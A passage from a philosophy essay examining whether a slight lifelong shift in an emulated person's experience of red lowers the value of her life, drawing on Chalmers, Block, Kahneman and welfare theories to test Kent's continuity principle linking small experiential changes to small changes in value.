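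The experiment also could not have detected a slight shift in one person. Combining 128 people's answers hides individual differences, because a person whose reds are slightly orange cancels out one whose reds are slightly purple. The 93 colours were also probably too far apart, since a red shifted by three just-noticeable differences would often still be closer to the original red than to any other colour in the set. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching individuals would take more than 4,000 judgements from each person, and suggest that tests of just-noticeable differences might give a finer map. A later discussion, *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026), credits these methods with showing that colour space is largely the same across people and with detecting individual variation, but its example of variation is again colour blindness.

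Allen describes the hypothesis behind this research as the full structural view, that people whose experiences have the same structure have the same experiences. In the 2025 paper, Kawakita and colleagues more cautiously treat a matching structure as necessary for having the same experiences but not sufficient. One of their reasons is that large language models can produce colour similarities that match people's, but this does not show that the models see colours.

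### The same program with a different red

Functionalism holds that experience depends only on a system's functional organisation, the pattern in which its states cause one another and the system's behaviour. The emulated Alice is software, so for her that pattern is the computation. On this view, two runs of the same computation have the same experiences, and her reds can shift only if the computation changes. Because her experience of red affects how she sorts fabrics and judges whether fruit is ripe, that change could show in her behaviour.

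Kent, however, leaves open the possibility that the type of consciousness a system has also depends on its physical substrate. If so, the designers might shift Alice's reds by running the same program on a different kind of chip. This would be the most isolated version of the shift, because she would make the same choices and describe her life in the same words.

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) argues that a silicon copy that works exactly as a brain does is extremely unlikely to have different experiences. For the sake of argument, he first assumes that it can. Suppose that a man has a silicon counterpart whose chips are connected as his neurons are and do exactly what his neurons do. Both look at the same apple, and it looks red to the man but blue to his counterpart.

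If we turned the man into his counterpart by replacing a tenth of his brain at a time, the apple would have to go from looking red to looking blue over the ten replacements. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to add up to the difference between them, so at least one replacement must make a difference that a single person who had both experiences would notice.

Chalmers next imagines someone with both versions of that tenth of the brain, one made of neurons and one of chips, and a switch that determines which is in use. Flipping the switch changes the colour the person experiences when looking at the apple, and flipping it back restores the old colour. Chalmers calls this "dancing qualia" (qualia are the qualities of experiences). But the chips do just what the neurons did, so the rest of the brain works as it did before. The person does not exclaim or even think that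 the apple looks different.

Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational person could pay attention to such a change and not notice it. He adds that if the material could make this kind of difference, our own colours might be dancing all the time, because the molecules in our brains are constantly changing. He concludes that functional organisation determines experience in the natural world, though he accepts that dancing qualia may be logically possible.

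Kent's shift can avoid this argument because of a gap that Chalmers points out. He writes that there may be nine intermediate shades between a dark red and a slightly darker one, with neighbouring shades too close for anyone to tell apart. A shift of five just-noticeable differences, spread over ten replacements, comes to half of one at each step, which nobody would expect the person to notice.

Chalmers replies that colour experience may depend largely on a small area of the visual cortex. One could then replace the whole area at once, so that a single flip would produce the entire shift, and the argument would apply to any shift large enough to notice. He also thinks it would be arbitrary for nature to allow small differences of this kind but no large ones. But he calls the remaining possibility "unthreatening", because the differences would be too slight to be interesting. Kent makes a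 similar judgement about value, although Chalmers was concerned only with theories of consciousness.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, disputes Chalmers's argument even for large changes. He replies that if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals, it isn't absurd to suppose that introspection would miss a real change in experience. Such a miss is easier to accept for a slightly different red than for an apple that turns blue. Chalmers's argument therefore makes the isolated shift unlikely but doesn't rule it out, and it is weakest for the small shifts that interest Kent.

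### Inverted spectra and Inverted Earth

Some philosophers have also long argued that experience can vary while behaviour or function stays fixed. John Locke suggested in 1689 that a violet might look to one man as a marigold looks to another, though both men call the violet blue. Sydney Shoemaker defended a similar possibility with an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides into four steps.

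1. Someone could wake up one day with inverted colours and say so.
2. They could then learn to call blood "red" again while remembering that it used to look different.
3. They could forget how things used to look, after which they would behave just as they would have done without the inversion.
4. If all this is possible, someone could have had inverted colours from birth without anyone being able to tell.

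The first two steps are easy to accept if the shift is slight, since cataract patients go through something similar. The step about forgetting is harder to accept, because even if Alice forgot her old colours, scarlet would still look closer to orange than it once did, and she would judge the two to be more alike. Shoemaker and Block answer such objections by pointing to simpler or more symmetrical forms of colour vision that other creatures might have. That may be enough for an argument about consciousness in general, but it doesn't answer the objection in Alice's case, because she has human colour vision.

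Critics such as Daniel Dennett have also asked why the colours should stay inverted, rather than return to normal, once a person has adapted completely and forgotten the change. Tomatoes kept looking blue to the subjects throughout Grush and colleagues' experiment, which gives some reason to doubt that the colours would return to normal, but those subjects had not adapted completely or forgotten the change.

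Undetectable colour inversion would refute only the claim that behaviour determines experience. Functionalists can accept such inversion, because two programs can produce the same behaviour by different computations. Inversion would count against functionalism only if the same computation could produce different colour experiences, and supporters of that argument have relied largely on how easy this is to conceive. A functional duplicate with no experience at all is equally easy to conceive, so inverted colours add little to the case against functionalism. Being conceivable also does not make something possible. Before chemists investigated gold, people could conceive of it having an atomic number other than 79, but it could not have had one.

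Block (1990), in *Inverted Earth*, tries to avoid the problems about memory and adaptation. In his story, scientists knock you out, put colour-inverting lenses in your eyes and take you to a planet where everything has the complementary colour of its counterpart on Earth. The sky there is yellow, and the inhabitants call it "blue". Your lenses cancel the difference, so the sky still looks blue to you and you notice nothing. Block argues that after 50 years you mean by "blue" what your neighbours mean, and your beliefs about the colour of the sky are true. By then, your experience of the sky guides how you deal with yellow things, as an experience of yellow does on Earth, but it still feels like seeing blue.

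Block argues against a functionalism that defines experiences partly by their causes in the world. His story is a much weaker objection to a functionalism that defines them only by what happens inside the head, because nothing there has to change, and on Block's account the experience does not change either. Others reject his claim that the sky would keep looking blue. Bartlett's *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth* describes a view on which moving to a place with a different-coloured sky must eventually change what your experiences of the sky are like, because it changes which colour they represent.

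A milder version of Inverted Earth would be easy to set up for Alice. The designers could make the red things in her simulated world slightly more orange and adjust her simulated eyes to cancel the difference. Everything downstream of her eyes would then run exactly as before. On Block's view, her experience of red would stay the same, but on the view Bartlett describes, it would eventually shift, although nothing in her behaviour could reveal the change.

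### How much isolation Kent needs

A perfectly isolated shift thus makes sense if experience depends on the material of the computer or on what Alice's experiences represent in her surroundings. It makes no sense on the structural view, which allows red to shift only if other colours change slightly too. It also makes no sense on functionalism about the computation, where the accompanying changes may extend beyond colour.

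Functionalist designers who removed every side effect of the shift would also remove the shift itself. They might adjust Alice's appetite so that the beef looked as good as before, then her attention so that the berries stood out as much, then her judgements so that scarlet seemed no closer to orange. But on their view, her red was different only because of differences like these, so each correction would move it back towards normal.

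Kent can accept this, because his clause permits side effects that are not significant. A changed computation can have very small effects. Alice might take a moment longer to find a berry, or occasionally choose a different jumper. If a different jumper led to a different marriage, Kent's claim would not apply to that run, because the side effect would be significant. His claim holds on all of these views as long as some changes to the program shift her reds and have only minor effects on the rest of her experience.

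Much then depends on what "significant" means. If it means significant for the value of Alice's life, the clause rules out every way the shift could matter much except through the shade itself, and Kent is claiming only that a slight difference in shade has little value of its own. Nobody could then tell whether a particular shift met the condition without first deciding how much its side effects mattered. If "significant" instead means large as a change in experience, Kent must also show that small changes in appetite, attention and memory make little difference to the value of a life. He needs this second meaning if a machine is to apply his rule, because he wants it to judge whether lives have similar value by measuring how similar they are.

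## The principle that small changes in experience make small changes in value

The machine that Kent worries about would need a definition of "sufficiently similar" before it could treat two lives as roughly equal in value. Kent asks whether a formula could supply one:

d(L, L′) < ε implies |V(L) − V(L′)| < δ(ε)

Here L and L′ are two lives, for example Alice's with ordinary reds and Alice's with shifted reds. Their values are the numbers V(L) and V(L′), and the vertical bars give the size of the gap between them, regardless of which life is better. The distance d(L, L′) measures how different the two lives are in experience. Epsilon (ε) is any limit on that distance, and delta (δ) is a function that turns each such limit into a limit on the gap in value. If δ(ε) = 2ε, for example, two lives less than 0.1 apart must differ in value by less than 0.2.

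Kent requires δ to be continuous, meaning it has no jumps, and δ(0) to be zero. The permitted gap in value therefore shrinks to zero as two lives become more alike. The same δ applies to every pair of lives, so Kent cannot use one standard for painters and another for accountants.

Under the formula, lives that are close must have similar values, but the converse doesn't hold. Alice's and Bob's emulated lives are very different, though equally valuable by stipulation. The formula also places no limit on how much the values of two lives can differ if the lives are infinitely far apart. Kent thinks it plausible that any sensible distance between any two people now living would be infinite for practical purposes, and he warns that other measures could give an excuse to people who want to dehumanise a disfavoured group. Two runs of Alice are supposed to be close enough for the formula to apply.

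### Continuity and sensitivity

A continuous function can be very steep. Suppose Alice's life is worth 100 with ordinary reds, and its value falls steadily to 50 as her reds shift by one just-noticeable difference, then stays there. Kent's formula holds with δ(ε) = 50ε, yet a barely detectable change in red halves the value of her life. Continuity guarantees that some sufficiently small shift would do almost no harm, but a shift of three just-noticeable differences may not be small enough.

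Kent seems aware of this, because he first describes the continuity principle as coming "along with some bounds on the derivatives". A derivative is the rate at which one quantity changes with another, so a bound on it limits how steeply value can change. The bound does not appear in his formula, but his conclusion depends on it. The quantity that needs a limit is the sensitivity of value to experience, which is how much the value of a life changes for each unit of change in experience:

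sensitivity = |V(L) − V(L′)| / d(L, L′)

In the example it is 50 units of value per just-noticeable difference. If k is the highest sensitivity for any pair of lives, then

|V(L) − V(L′)| ≤ k × d(L, L′)

Some continuous functions have no such k. If the loss of value grew with the square root of the distance, a distance of 0.01 would lower the value by 0.1, a sensitivity of 10, and a distance of 0.0001 would lower it by 0.01, a sensitivity of 100. The sensitivity would keep rising as the distance shrank. Even when k exists, it may be too large, as 50 was. Kent needs a small k to show that a slight shift lowers value only slightly.

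Whether the sensitivity k is small depends on the unit of distance. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, point out that distances still satisfy the same mathematical conditions after all of them are multiplied by the same positive number. If we measured Alice's reds in tenths of a just-noticeable difference, k would drop from 50 to 5, though nothing about her would have changed. The distance would be ten times as large, so the loss would still be 50.

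### The value of a life as a sum over moments

A simple model helps to compare the brief glitch with the lifelong shift. Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, describe a life as a string of moments, each lasting up to three seconds, with more than 500 million of them in 70 years. One can give each moment a value and add the values up:

V(L) = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

*A new well-being atomism* (Hersch and Weltman, 2022) defends the view that a person's lifetime well-being is the sum of their well-being at each moment. When adding up moments, Kahneman and Riis assume that the order of good and bad moments does not affect the total and that all moments have equal weight.

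Nobody has measured the value of a second, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that Alice's emulated life lasts 60 years, or about 1.9 billion seconds including sleep, and that every second is equally good. A one-second glitch affects one part in 1.9 billion of her life. If it removes all the value of that second, she is as badly off as if her life had been one second shorter. If the second is so horrible that it takes a thousand ordinary seconds to make up for it, she loses the equivalent of about 17 minutes. The loss can be large only if a single moment can have an extreme value.

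This calculation doesn't require the glitch to be slight. The same 17-minute loss could come from a second of severe pain instead of a flicker in one pixel. Even if tiny changes in experience could greatly change the value of a moment, the glitch would barely reduce the value of the life, so long as no moment was extremely good or bad. Kahneman and Riis describe a similar case, in which someone listens to a long symphony on a disc that is scratched near the end. The shocking noise ruins only the memory of the experience, because the half hour of pleasure has already happened, though people say it ruined the whole experience. Alice's glitch differs from the scratch in that it leaves no memory.

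A lifelong shift touches every moment with red in it. Suppose first that Alice always has something red in view, and that the shift takes 0.01% off the value of each moment. Her life then loses 0.01% of its value, which is equivalent to about 2.2 days of life. In general,

cost in time = length of life × share of moments affected × share of value lost at each

If she sees red for six hours a day, the loss falls to about 13 hours. If each of those moments lost 1% of its value instead of 0.01%, the loss would rise to 55 days. A single second would have to be roughly 190,000 times as bad as an ordinary second is good to equal the loss of 2.2 days.

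For the glitch, Kent needs to assume only that no moment has an extreme value. For the shift, he must also assume that each moment with red in it loses very little value. He cannot derive this second assumption by treating the shift as a long series of glitches, each too small to matter, because 1.9 billion losses of one part in 1.9 billion add up to the entire value of the life.

People may be poor at judging how much duration matters. In an experiment that Kahneman and Riis describe, volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, they tended to choose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and added more. Kahneman and Riis explain that people judge a past episode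 mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Someone who assesses the lifelong shift by imagining one slightly orange tomato may make the same mistake, because the tomato looks the same whether the shift lasts a second or sixty years. The parallel is loose, since the volunteers were remembering their own pain while Kent's readers are imagining someone else's colours, but it is still a reason for adding up the effect over a lifetime before trusting the intuition.

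### How far the model can be trusted

Converting a loss of quality into days of life requires knowing how much better one moment is than another, not just which is better. Health economists routinely make such conversions. Kahneman and Riis give the example of judging ten years on dialysis to be worth eight years in perfect health. A loss of 0.01% is far too small for such judgements to detect, so the figure of 2.2 days only restates an assumed percentage in a more familiar unit.

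Many philosophers deny that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments. David Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time*, compares a life that rises from a deprived childhood to a peaceful old age with one that declines from a blissful childhood to a miserable old age. Even if both contain the same total of momentary well-being, the rising life seems better, which suggests that the order of the moments matters. But if a shift in experience lowered well-being by the same small proportion at every moment, a rising life would still rise. If red things were concentrated in Alice's old age, the shift would flatten the rise slightly, but by no more than it lowered well-being at individual moments. So this objection gives little extra reason to worry about a slightly different red.

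Hersch and Weltman still treat the value of a life as the sum of the values of its moments, but they allow a moment's value to depend on what happened before it. On their account, a Nobel Prize can add value to every later moment of the winner's life, including those in which she isn't thinking about it. One second could therefore change the value of the next billion seconds without changing what any of them is like. On such a view, we must assume that the glitch leaves no later trace in Alice's experience and also that it plays no part in the story of her life, though the second assumption is easy to accept for a flickering pixel.

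An emulation might also run faster than a brain, so that sixty years of Alice's life took six years on a clock outside the computer. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen (2023) asks which kind of duration determines how much a pleasant or unpleasant sensation counts. He argues that no known account of felt duration makes it plausible that felt duration does, though this seems the natural answer. If the program runs at a steady speed, the comparison between glitch and shift holds either way, because one second of Alice's emulated life is the same tiny fraction of her sixty years whether we count emulated seconds or seconds outside.

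### Two distances that disagree

Kent's formula uses a single distance between whole lives, but it does not include a rule for calculating that distance from the differences between moments. We could take the largest difference at any moment, or add up the differences over time. Suppose a vivid glitch makes red things look green for one second, a change of 100 just-noticeable differences, or "steps". A faint lifelong shift moves Alice's reds by three steps, and she sees red for six hours a day.

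| | Vivid glitch | Faint lifelong shift |
|---|---|---|
| Time affected | 1 second | about 470 million seconds |
| Largest difference at any moment | 100 steps | 3 steps |
| Difference summed over time | 100 step-seconds | about 1.4 billion step-seconds |

The life with the shift is much closer to Alice's ordinary life than the life with the glitch is when distance is measured by the largest difference, but about 14 million times further away when it is measured by the summed difference. Which lives "differ little in experience" therefore depends on the measure, and Kent does not say which he has in mind. His "slightly modulated" reds are a slight change only when measured by the largest difference.

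Both distances can give correct limits on the change in value, but the summed difference gives tighter ones. Suppose that each step takes at most 0.01% off the value of the moment in which it occurs. The largest difference does not reflect how long a change lasts, so a limit based on it has to allow for a change that lasts throughout the life. It limits the loss from the shift to 0.03% of Alice's life, or about 6.6 days. It limits the loss from the vivid glitch to 1%, or seven months, even though the tomatoes look green for only one second. The summed difference limits the loss from the glitch to a hundredth of a second. It limits the loss from the shift to about 1.6 days, because it leaves out the hours when nothing red is in view.

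The summed difference therefore suits a value that is itself a sum. But by this measure the shifted life isn't close to the ordinary one, so Kent can't argue that it must be almost as good because it is close. The loss of value is small only because of the assumption that a step of red matters so little at each moment.

Either distance also needs a way to pair up the moments of two lives. If the shifted Alice once took a second longer to find a berry, and everything afterwards happened a second late, comparing the lives by clock time would pair every later moment with the wrong one. The lives would look very different despite containing nearly the same experiences. Designers would have to match the lives by event instead, which is easy after a short delay but harder if the lives drift further apart.

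Counting steps has a weakness too, because it can overstate large differences. In *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space*, Stark, Turton and Bujack showed 755 people sets of three colours and asked which of the two outer colours differed more from the middle one. Some sets lay on a line from green to pink and others on a line from blue to orange. The researchers predicted the answers best by assuming that a large difference looks smaller than the sum of the small differences that make it up. The strength of this effect differed between the two lines, so no single correction works for all colours.

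The vivid glitch would therefore look less than 100 times as different as a single step, though surely still more different than the faint shift. The finding matters more for estimates that scale down the loss from a drastic shift to get the loss from a slight one, for example by taking a fiftieth of the drop in Grush and colleagues' food ratings. That method assumes that fifty small differences add up exactly to the large one. If they add up to more, and if enjoyment depends on how different the food looks, a slight shift would reduce enjoyment by more than a fiftieth as much as the drastic one.

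### Keeping value out of the distance

The continuity principle becomes trivial if the distance already includes value. Take any distance d and define a new one:

d*(L, L′) = d(L, L′) + |V(L) − V(L′)|

If two lives are less than ε apart by this measure, their values differ by less than ε, because the gap in value is part of the distance. Kent's formula then holds with δ(ε) = ε whatever V is. It holds even on a theory on which one flickering pixel ruins a life, because the ruined life counts as far away. The new measure also satisfies the standard mathematical conditions for a distance, which Kleiner and Ludwig set out, so those conditions don't prevent a distance from including value. They require that distances are never negative, that they are zero only between a thing and itself, that the distance from L to L′ is the same as the distance back, and that a detour is never shorter than the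 direct route.

The circularity in d* can also arise by accident. Judges asked to rate how similar two lives were "in all important respects" would probably rate a life of pain as very unlike a life of pleasure partly because the life of pain is worse. The isolation clause carries the same risk if "significant" consequences are those that affect the life's value.

A distance can also make the principle trivial even if it isn't defined in terms of value. If every two different lives are exactly one unit apart, no two are closer than that, so the formula never constrains lives that differ only slightly. Kleiner and Ludwig note that any set of experiences can be given this all-or-nothing structure, which is why they think we learn nothing about consciousness from the mere fact that it can.

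To have content, the principle needs a measure of distance between experiences that does not depend on their value and that makes slight shifts small. Discriminability is one basis for such a measure. *Modelling, Measuring and Compensating Color Weak Vision* (2015) derives the distance between colours from one observer's discrimination thresholds, without using judgements of which colours are pleasant or important. These thresholds give a unit of length at each point in colour space, which can vary with place and direction. The distance between two very different colours is the length of the shortest path between them, measured in these units.

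Another basis is how similar the experiences seem, as in the colour maps built from people's judgements. Researchers can also measure similarity indirectly, for example from relative processing times (Fleming and Shea 2024). Lee (2021), in *Modeling Mental Qualities*, objects that such maps represent each experience as a point and so leave out how precise it is. Alice may see an apple as crimson when she looks straight at it, but only as some sort of red when it is at the edge of her vision. A shift of three steps has a definite size when she looks straight at the apple, but might make no difference at the edge of her vision. If so, summing the difference over all the time that something red is anywhere in view overstates the shift.

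Kleiner and Ludwig raise a more basic doubt. They think people experience some colours as more alike than others but don't experience a numerical distance between them, so such a distance can only be an auxiliary tool for describing experience. Kent can accept this. A thermometer is useful even though nobody feels warmth as a number, and his machine needs only a measure that reliably ranks smaller changes below larger ones.

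A distance that is independent of value has a different problem, because it may count two changes as equal when one matters much more than the other. Pain also has just-noticeable differences. Suppose that one extra step of pain at every moment would reduce the value of Alice's life by 1%, while one step of red would reduce it by 0.001%. If a single k applies to both, it must be at least 1% per step. The principle then guarantees only that a three-step shift in red reduces the value of her life by no more than 3%, equivalent to 1.8 years out of sixty, although the actual loss in this example is equivalent to about 16 hours.

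The designers could get a much tighter limit by counting one step of pain as a thousand steps of red. But they could choose that number only by judging how much pain matters compared with colour, so the distance would again depend on value. If they leave the steps as they are, Kent needs a separate argument that changes in red in particular have little effect on the value of a life.

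## How much a shade of red matters on different theories of welfare

An argument that a slightly different red makes Alice's life only a little worse depends on an account of what makes a life good for the person living it. Philosophers call this kind of value welfare or well-being, and they disagree about where it comes from. Hedonists think only pleasure and pain count. Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Each theory implies a different sensitivity, meaning the share of value Alice's life loses for each step of change in her reds.

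### Pleasure

If the shift leaves the valence of every experience unchanged, hedonism implies a sensitivity of exactly zero. The shifted life contains as much pleasure and pain as the ordinary one, so they are equally valuable however large the distance between them. Tomatoes could look blue to Alice for sixty years without making her life any worse, provided that she enjoyed everything as much as before. A hedonist can therefore make a stronger claim than Kent, who asks only about slight shifts.

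Whether valence can stay fixed depends partly on what pleasure is. In *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?*, van der Deijl (2018) distinguishes the view that all pleasant experiences share a certain quality of feeling from the view that an experience is pleasant because the person likes or wants it for how it feels. If the first view is right, the designers must preserve the pleasant feeling itself, which might depend on how a particular scarlet looks, so a more orange scarlet could feel slightly more or less pleasant. If the second is right, they need only ensure that Alice likes her new reds as much as she would have liked the old ones.

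Seeing red often has no valence to preserve. Chalmers points out in *Sentience and Moral Status* that many ordinary perceptual experiences seem neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and Alice probably has no feelings about the red of a passing bus. If she enjoys red things for ten minutes a day, and the shift makes those minutes 1% less valuable, she loses the equivalent of about a day and a half over sixty years. If the shift affected all six hours of red she sees each day, she would lose the equivalent of 55 days.

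### What Alice wants

On a desire theory, the shift matters only if it frustrates or satisfies some desire. Most people have no desire about exactly how red should look, and if Alice has none, the sensitivity is again zero. But someone about to have her brain scanned might well form one. She might tell the designers that she wants tomatoes to keep looking exactly as they do now.

Kent assumes that an emulation continues the life of the person scanned, so the wish that the designers frustrate is Alice's own. On the simplest desire theory, this is bad for her even if she never finds out. How bad it is depends on how strongly she wants to keep her old reds, which one could measure by asking how much emulated life she would give up to keep them. If she would give up one day in sixty years to avoid a shift of three steps, the shift reduces her life's value by about 0.005%, or 0.0015% per step.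 If she would give up a year, the reduction is 1.7%.

The word "exactly" in Alice's wish is a problem for Kent, because the slightest shift frustrates the wish as completely as a larger one. If the loss is w however small the shift, the sensitivity at distance d is w/d, which rises without limit as d approaches zero. The continuity principle then fails, although the jump in value is never larger than w. A wish for reds that look much the same avoids this problem, because a tiny shift does not frustrate it. This is probably what most people would mean, since their own reds already vary a little as their eyes age.

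Her reason for the wish matters too. Chalmers distinguishes desires based on feeling, such as wanting good food because one will enjoy it, from desires based on a judgement that something is important. If Alice wants her old reds because she enjoys them, an equally enjoyable red satisfies her desire, but it doesn't if she wants them because she thinks an emulation ought to be faithful. Chalmers considers the two kinds of desire about equally significant morally.

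In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies ties desire more closely to feeling. He holds that to feel a desire for something is to feel pleasure at the thought of having it or displeasure at the thought of not having it. Chalmers reports that Smithies also appeals to Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on radios for no purpose, not even to hear news or music. Smithies thinks Radioman has no good reason to do this and does not really want to. Chalmers thinks he does want to and so has some reason, though not an especially good one. If Alice insisted on her old red but neither enjoyed it nor thought it important, her wish would be much like Radioman's, and neither philosopher would give it much weight.

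The emulation starts with Alice's desires, but these can change. Alice might notice the difference, miss her old reds for three months and then stop minding. A desire theorist who counts only the desires people have at the time would count a frustrated wish for those three months, or 0.4% of her emulated life. One who also counts past desires would count it for all sixty years. That seems excessive for most abandoned wishes, since wanting to drive trains at six doesn't make a person's life worse at fifty. There is a stronger case for counting Alice's wish, because she formed it as an adult with precisely this future in mind.

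She might also come to prefer the new reds, in which case restoring the old ones would frustrate her. Or she might never notice the change. In Kent's example, the emulated Alice seems to live among other people in an interesting world. If she doesn't know that she is an emulation, she is unlikely to wonder whether the emulation is faithful. Some desire theorists, including Chris Heathwood, have defended a subjective version of the theory, on which welfare depends on whether the person believes she has what she wants, so an unnoticed shift would not make her worse off.

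The designers could avoid frustrating anyone by deleting the wish when they shifted the reds. But changing what Alice cares about is more serious than changing how tomatoes look, and it may well violate the isolation clause.

People would differ widely in how much they minded a change in how they see red. A painter who has spent years mixing reds might give up months of life to keep them, while an accountant might not give up an hour. On a desire theory, Kent would have to set his single δ by the people who care most about their reds.

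### Accuracy and beauty

Objective-list theorists may count accurate perception as good in itself. If Block is right that neither Jack nor Jill is mistaken about the chip of paint, shifting Alice's reds does not make her perception less accurate. If the chip has one true shade that many people with normal vision slightly miss, nobody knows whether Alice saw it correctly before the shift. Perhaps she was equally likely to see tomatoes as five steps too orange or five steps too purple. A shift of three steps towards orange then leaves her either eight steps off or two, so her average error is still five. We should expect a loss of accuracy only if her ordinary reds were probably close to the truth, and the loss could not exceed three steps.

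This sort of accuracy is also unlikely to benefit anyone. Smithies argues that knowing random trivia is not good for a person unless it satisfies her curiosity or some other desire, and the exact shade of a tomato seems like trivia. Colour vision is useful mainly for telling things apart, and Alice loses little of that ability, because being worse at telling red from orange is offset by being better at telling red from purple.

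In Kent's thought experiment, Alice's friends may be only part of the simulation. Someone who valued truth enough to object to her seeing tomatoes three steps away from their true colour would object much more to her being wrong about whether her friends exist. Kent accepts that some people would see no value in a life that involved such deception, and suggests that they imagine emulating a whole community instead.

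Van der Deijl argues that pleasure cannot be the only good thing about experience, because a man who enjoyed one crude pleasure all his life and experienced nothing else of value would be missing a great deal. He adds novelty, self-understanding, aesthetic value and compassion. None of these is generally greater with one shade of red than with another. If the shift slightly weakens the effect of paintings that set scarlet against orange, it slightly strengthens the effect of those that set scarlet against violet. She would not see either kind quite as the painter did, but the same is true of anyone whose visual pigments differ from the painter's. The shift might even add novelty, because every red would be new to her for a few weeks.

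On van der Deijl's view, these goods count only in experiences that contain some pleasure, and they count for more the better a life already is. The same loss of beauty would therefore reduce a happy Alice's welfare more than an unhappy Alice's, and it would not reduce the welfare of someone in constant pain.

### Experience that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant

Some philosophers think that experience matters even when it is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If they are right, a change in how Alice experiences red might matter in a way that no measurement of her pleasure could detect.

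Chalmers imagines beings he calls philosophical Vulcans, a more extreme version of the unemotional characters in *Star Trek*. They perceive, think and pursue goals such as advancing science, but never feel pleasure, pain or any other positive or negative emotion. He thinks it would be wrong to kill five of them to save one human, and monstrous to kill one to avoid an hour's drive. He concludes that a being can have moral status, meaning it matters for its own sake, even if it cannot have such feelings.

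He supports this with an argument about people whose pleasures and pains are all extremely faint. If they matter as much as everyone else, it is hard to see how the tiny step from faint feelings to none could make a huge moral difference. If they matter only a fraction as much, real people with a narrow emotional range must matter less than others, which Chalmers finds monstrous. The first half of this argument resembles Kent's continuity principle because it assumes that a small change in experience cannot make a huge difference to how much someone matters. Smithies would reject that assumption when the change removes the capacity for pleasure and pain.

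Smithies also distrusts the judgement about killing. He points out that destroying a rainforest or a great painting for one's own convenience would be monstrous, though neither has welfare. Vulcans might likewise matter only because of their effects on others. Chalmers replies that even if a Vulcan's death affected nobody else, killing one would be about as bad as killing a human.

Even if Chalmers is right, his argument does not help rank shades of red, because it concerns who matters rather than how well anyone's life is going. He says he would not choose to become a Vulcan himself, though he thinks Vulcans matter. He also attributes their status mainly to their conscious thought and agency, which a shifted red does not change. He is much less sure that sensory experience alone would give a being this status, as in Smithies's example of a blob on the ocean floor that experiences only occasional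 brightness.

Lee (2018), in *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?*, disputes Thomas Nagel's suggestion that experience itself adds something "emphatically positive" to a life, beyond the good and bad things experienced. Lee imagines two worlds, each containing a single creature. One creature has a faint experience of brightness, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and the other is in a permanent dreamless sleep. He sees no reason to think the first world is better.

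Lee then replaces the brightness with pain. If consciousness has substantial value, a creature that feels only pain must still be better off conscious than asleep at some level of pain, which Lee finds hard to believe. If consciousness has so little value that the faintest pain outweighs it, the question hardly matters. He accepts that people who do not share these intuitions may have nothing further to argue about.

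Their disagreement makes no difference to the shifted red. Let c be the value that a moment has simply because it is conscious, and vᵢ the value that moment i has because of its valence. A life of n conscious moments is then worth

V(L) = nc + (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

The shift changes neither n nor c, and the isolation clause keeps the other terms fixed, or nearly so. The sensitivity is therefore zero whether c is large, as Nagel thought, or zero, as Lee thinks. Lee also considers a version in which c depends on how much consciousness a creature has, perhaps measured by the number of ways its experience can vary. On that version, Alice would lose something if she saw only in black and white, because her experience would vary in fewer ways, but she would lose nothing by seeing a different red.

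Ranking the two reds requires claiming that some shades are better to experience than others, even for people who don't enjoy or want them more. A case in Lennon's *The Value of Cognitive Experience* makes this hard to accept. Sensory Coma Sam is in a coma and experiences only random coloured items drifting past. Sam cannot think, want anything or feel pleasure or pain. Lennon judges that these experiences do Sam no good, and uses the case against the view that every experience adds to welfare. If shades had values of their own, some days would also be better for Sam than others because of which colours appeared, which is even less plausible.

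One could object that colours are worth more in a mind like Alice's than in Sam's. G. E. Moore held that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts, as with consciousness of a beautiful thing. Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, doubts that richness alone is enough to make experience valuable. He imagines laboratory-grown brain tissue with vivid and varied visual experiences but no valence, and thinks it would have no more interests than a plant. He asks why adding more experiences that have no value should at some point make the collection valuable. Moore's principle allows for such a point, but it doesn't favour either red, because each would be part of almost the same whole.

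Two recent papers treat consciousness as what makes someone capable of faring well or badly, rather than as something that itself makes her fare well. Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, imagines a subject called Zero who can experience only grey and feels nothing about it. Lee thinks Zero's welfare is exactly zero, just as a photon's electric charge is zero, whereas a houseplant has no level of welfare at all.

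Van der Deijl (2025), in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, reaches a similar position using the example of Constanze, a woman whose illness makes the good and bad in her experience always cancel out. If a cure existed, we would clearly owe it to her for her own sake, so she matters even though her experience has no value for her overall. On both accounts, Alice's experience makes her someone who matters, and it would do so equally well with either red.

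Shepherd also discusses Peter Railton's condition that nothing can be good for a person unless she would find it at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and fully aware. This suggests testing Alice's reds by letting her live with both and seeing whether she prefers one. Chalmers is inclined to reject the condition. Without it, one red could be better for Alice even if she would never care which she had, but anyone who claimed this would need some other reason to favor that red.

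The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value*, an agenda for philosophical research, leaves open whether complex or rich experience matters apart from its valence. It also suggests that the leading theories of welfare may agree about most real lives and disagree sharply only about strange imaginary ones, such as a life devoted to counting blades of grass. The shifted red is also a strange imaginary case, but the theories nearly agree about it as long as its valence stays fixed and Alice has no wishes about it.

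### A slightly lower mood

Kent's brief glitch can affect an emotion instead of a pixel, but the choice hardly matters when the glitch is so short. If Alice felt slightly gloomier for one second, and that made the second worth 1% less, she would lose the equivalent of a hundredth of a second of life. His condition that lifelong changes be "sufficiently small" covers moods as well as colours, but his only example is the colour red.

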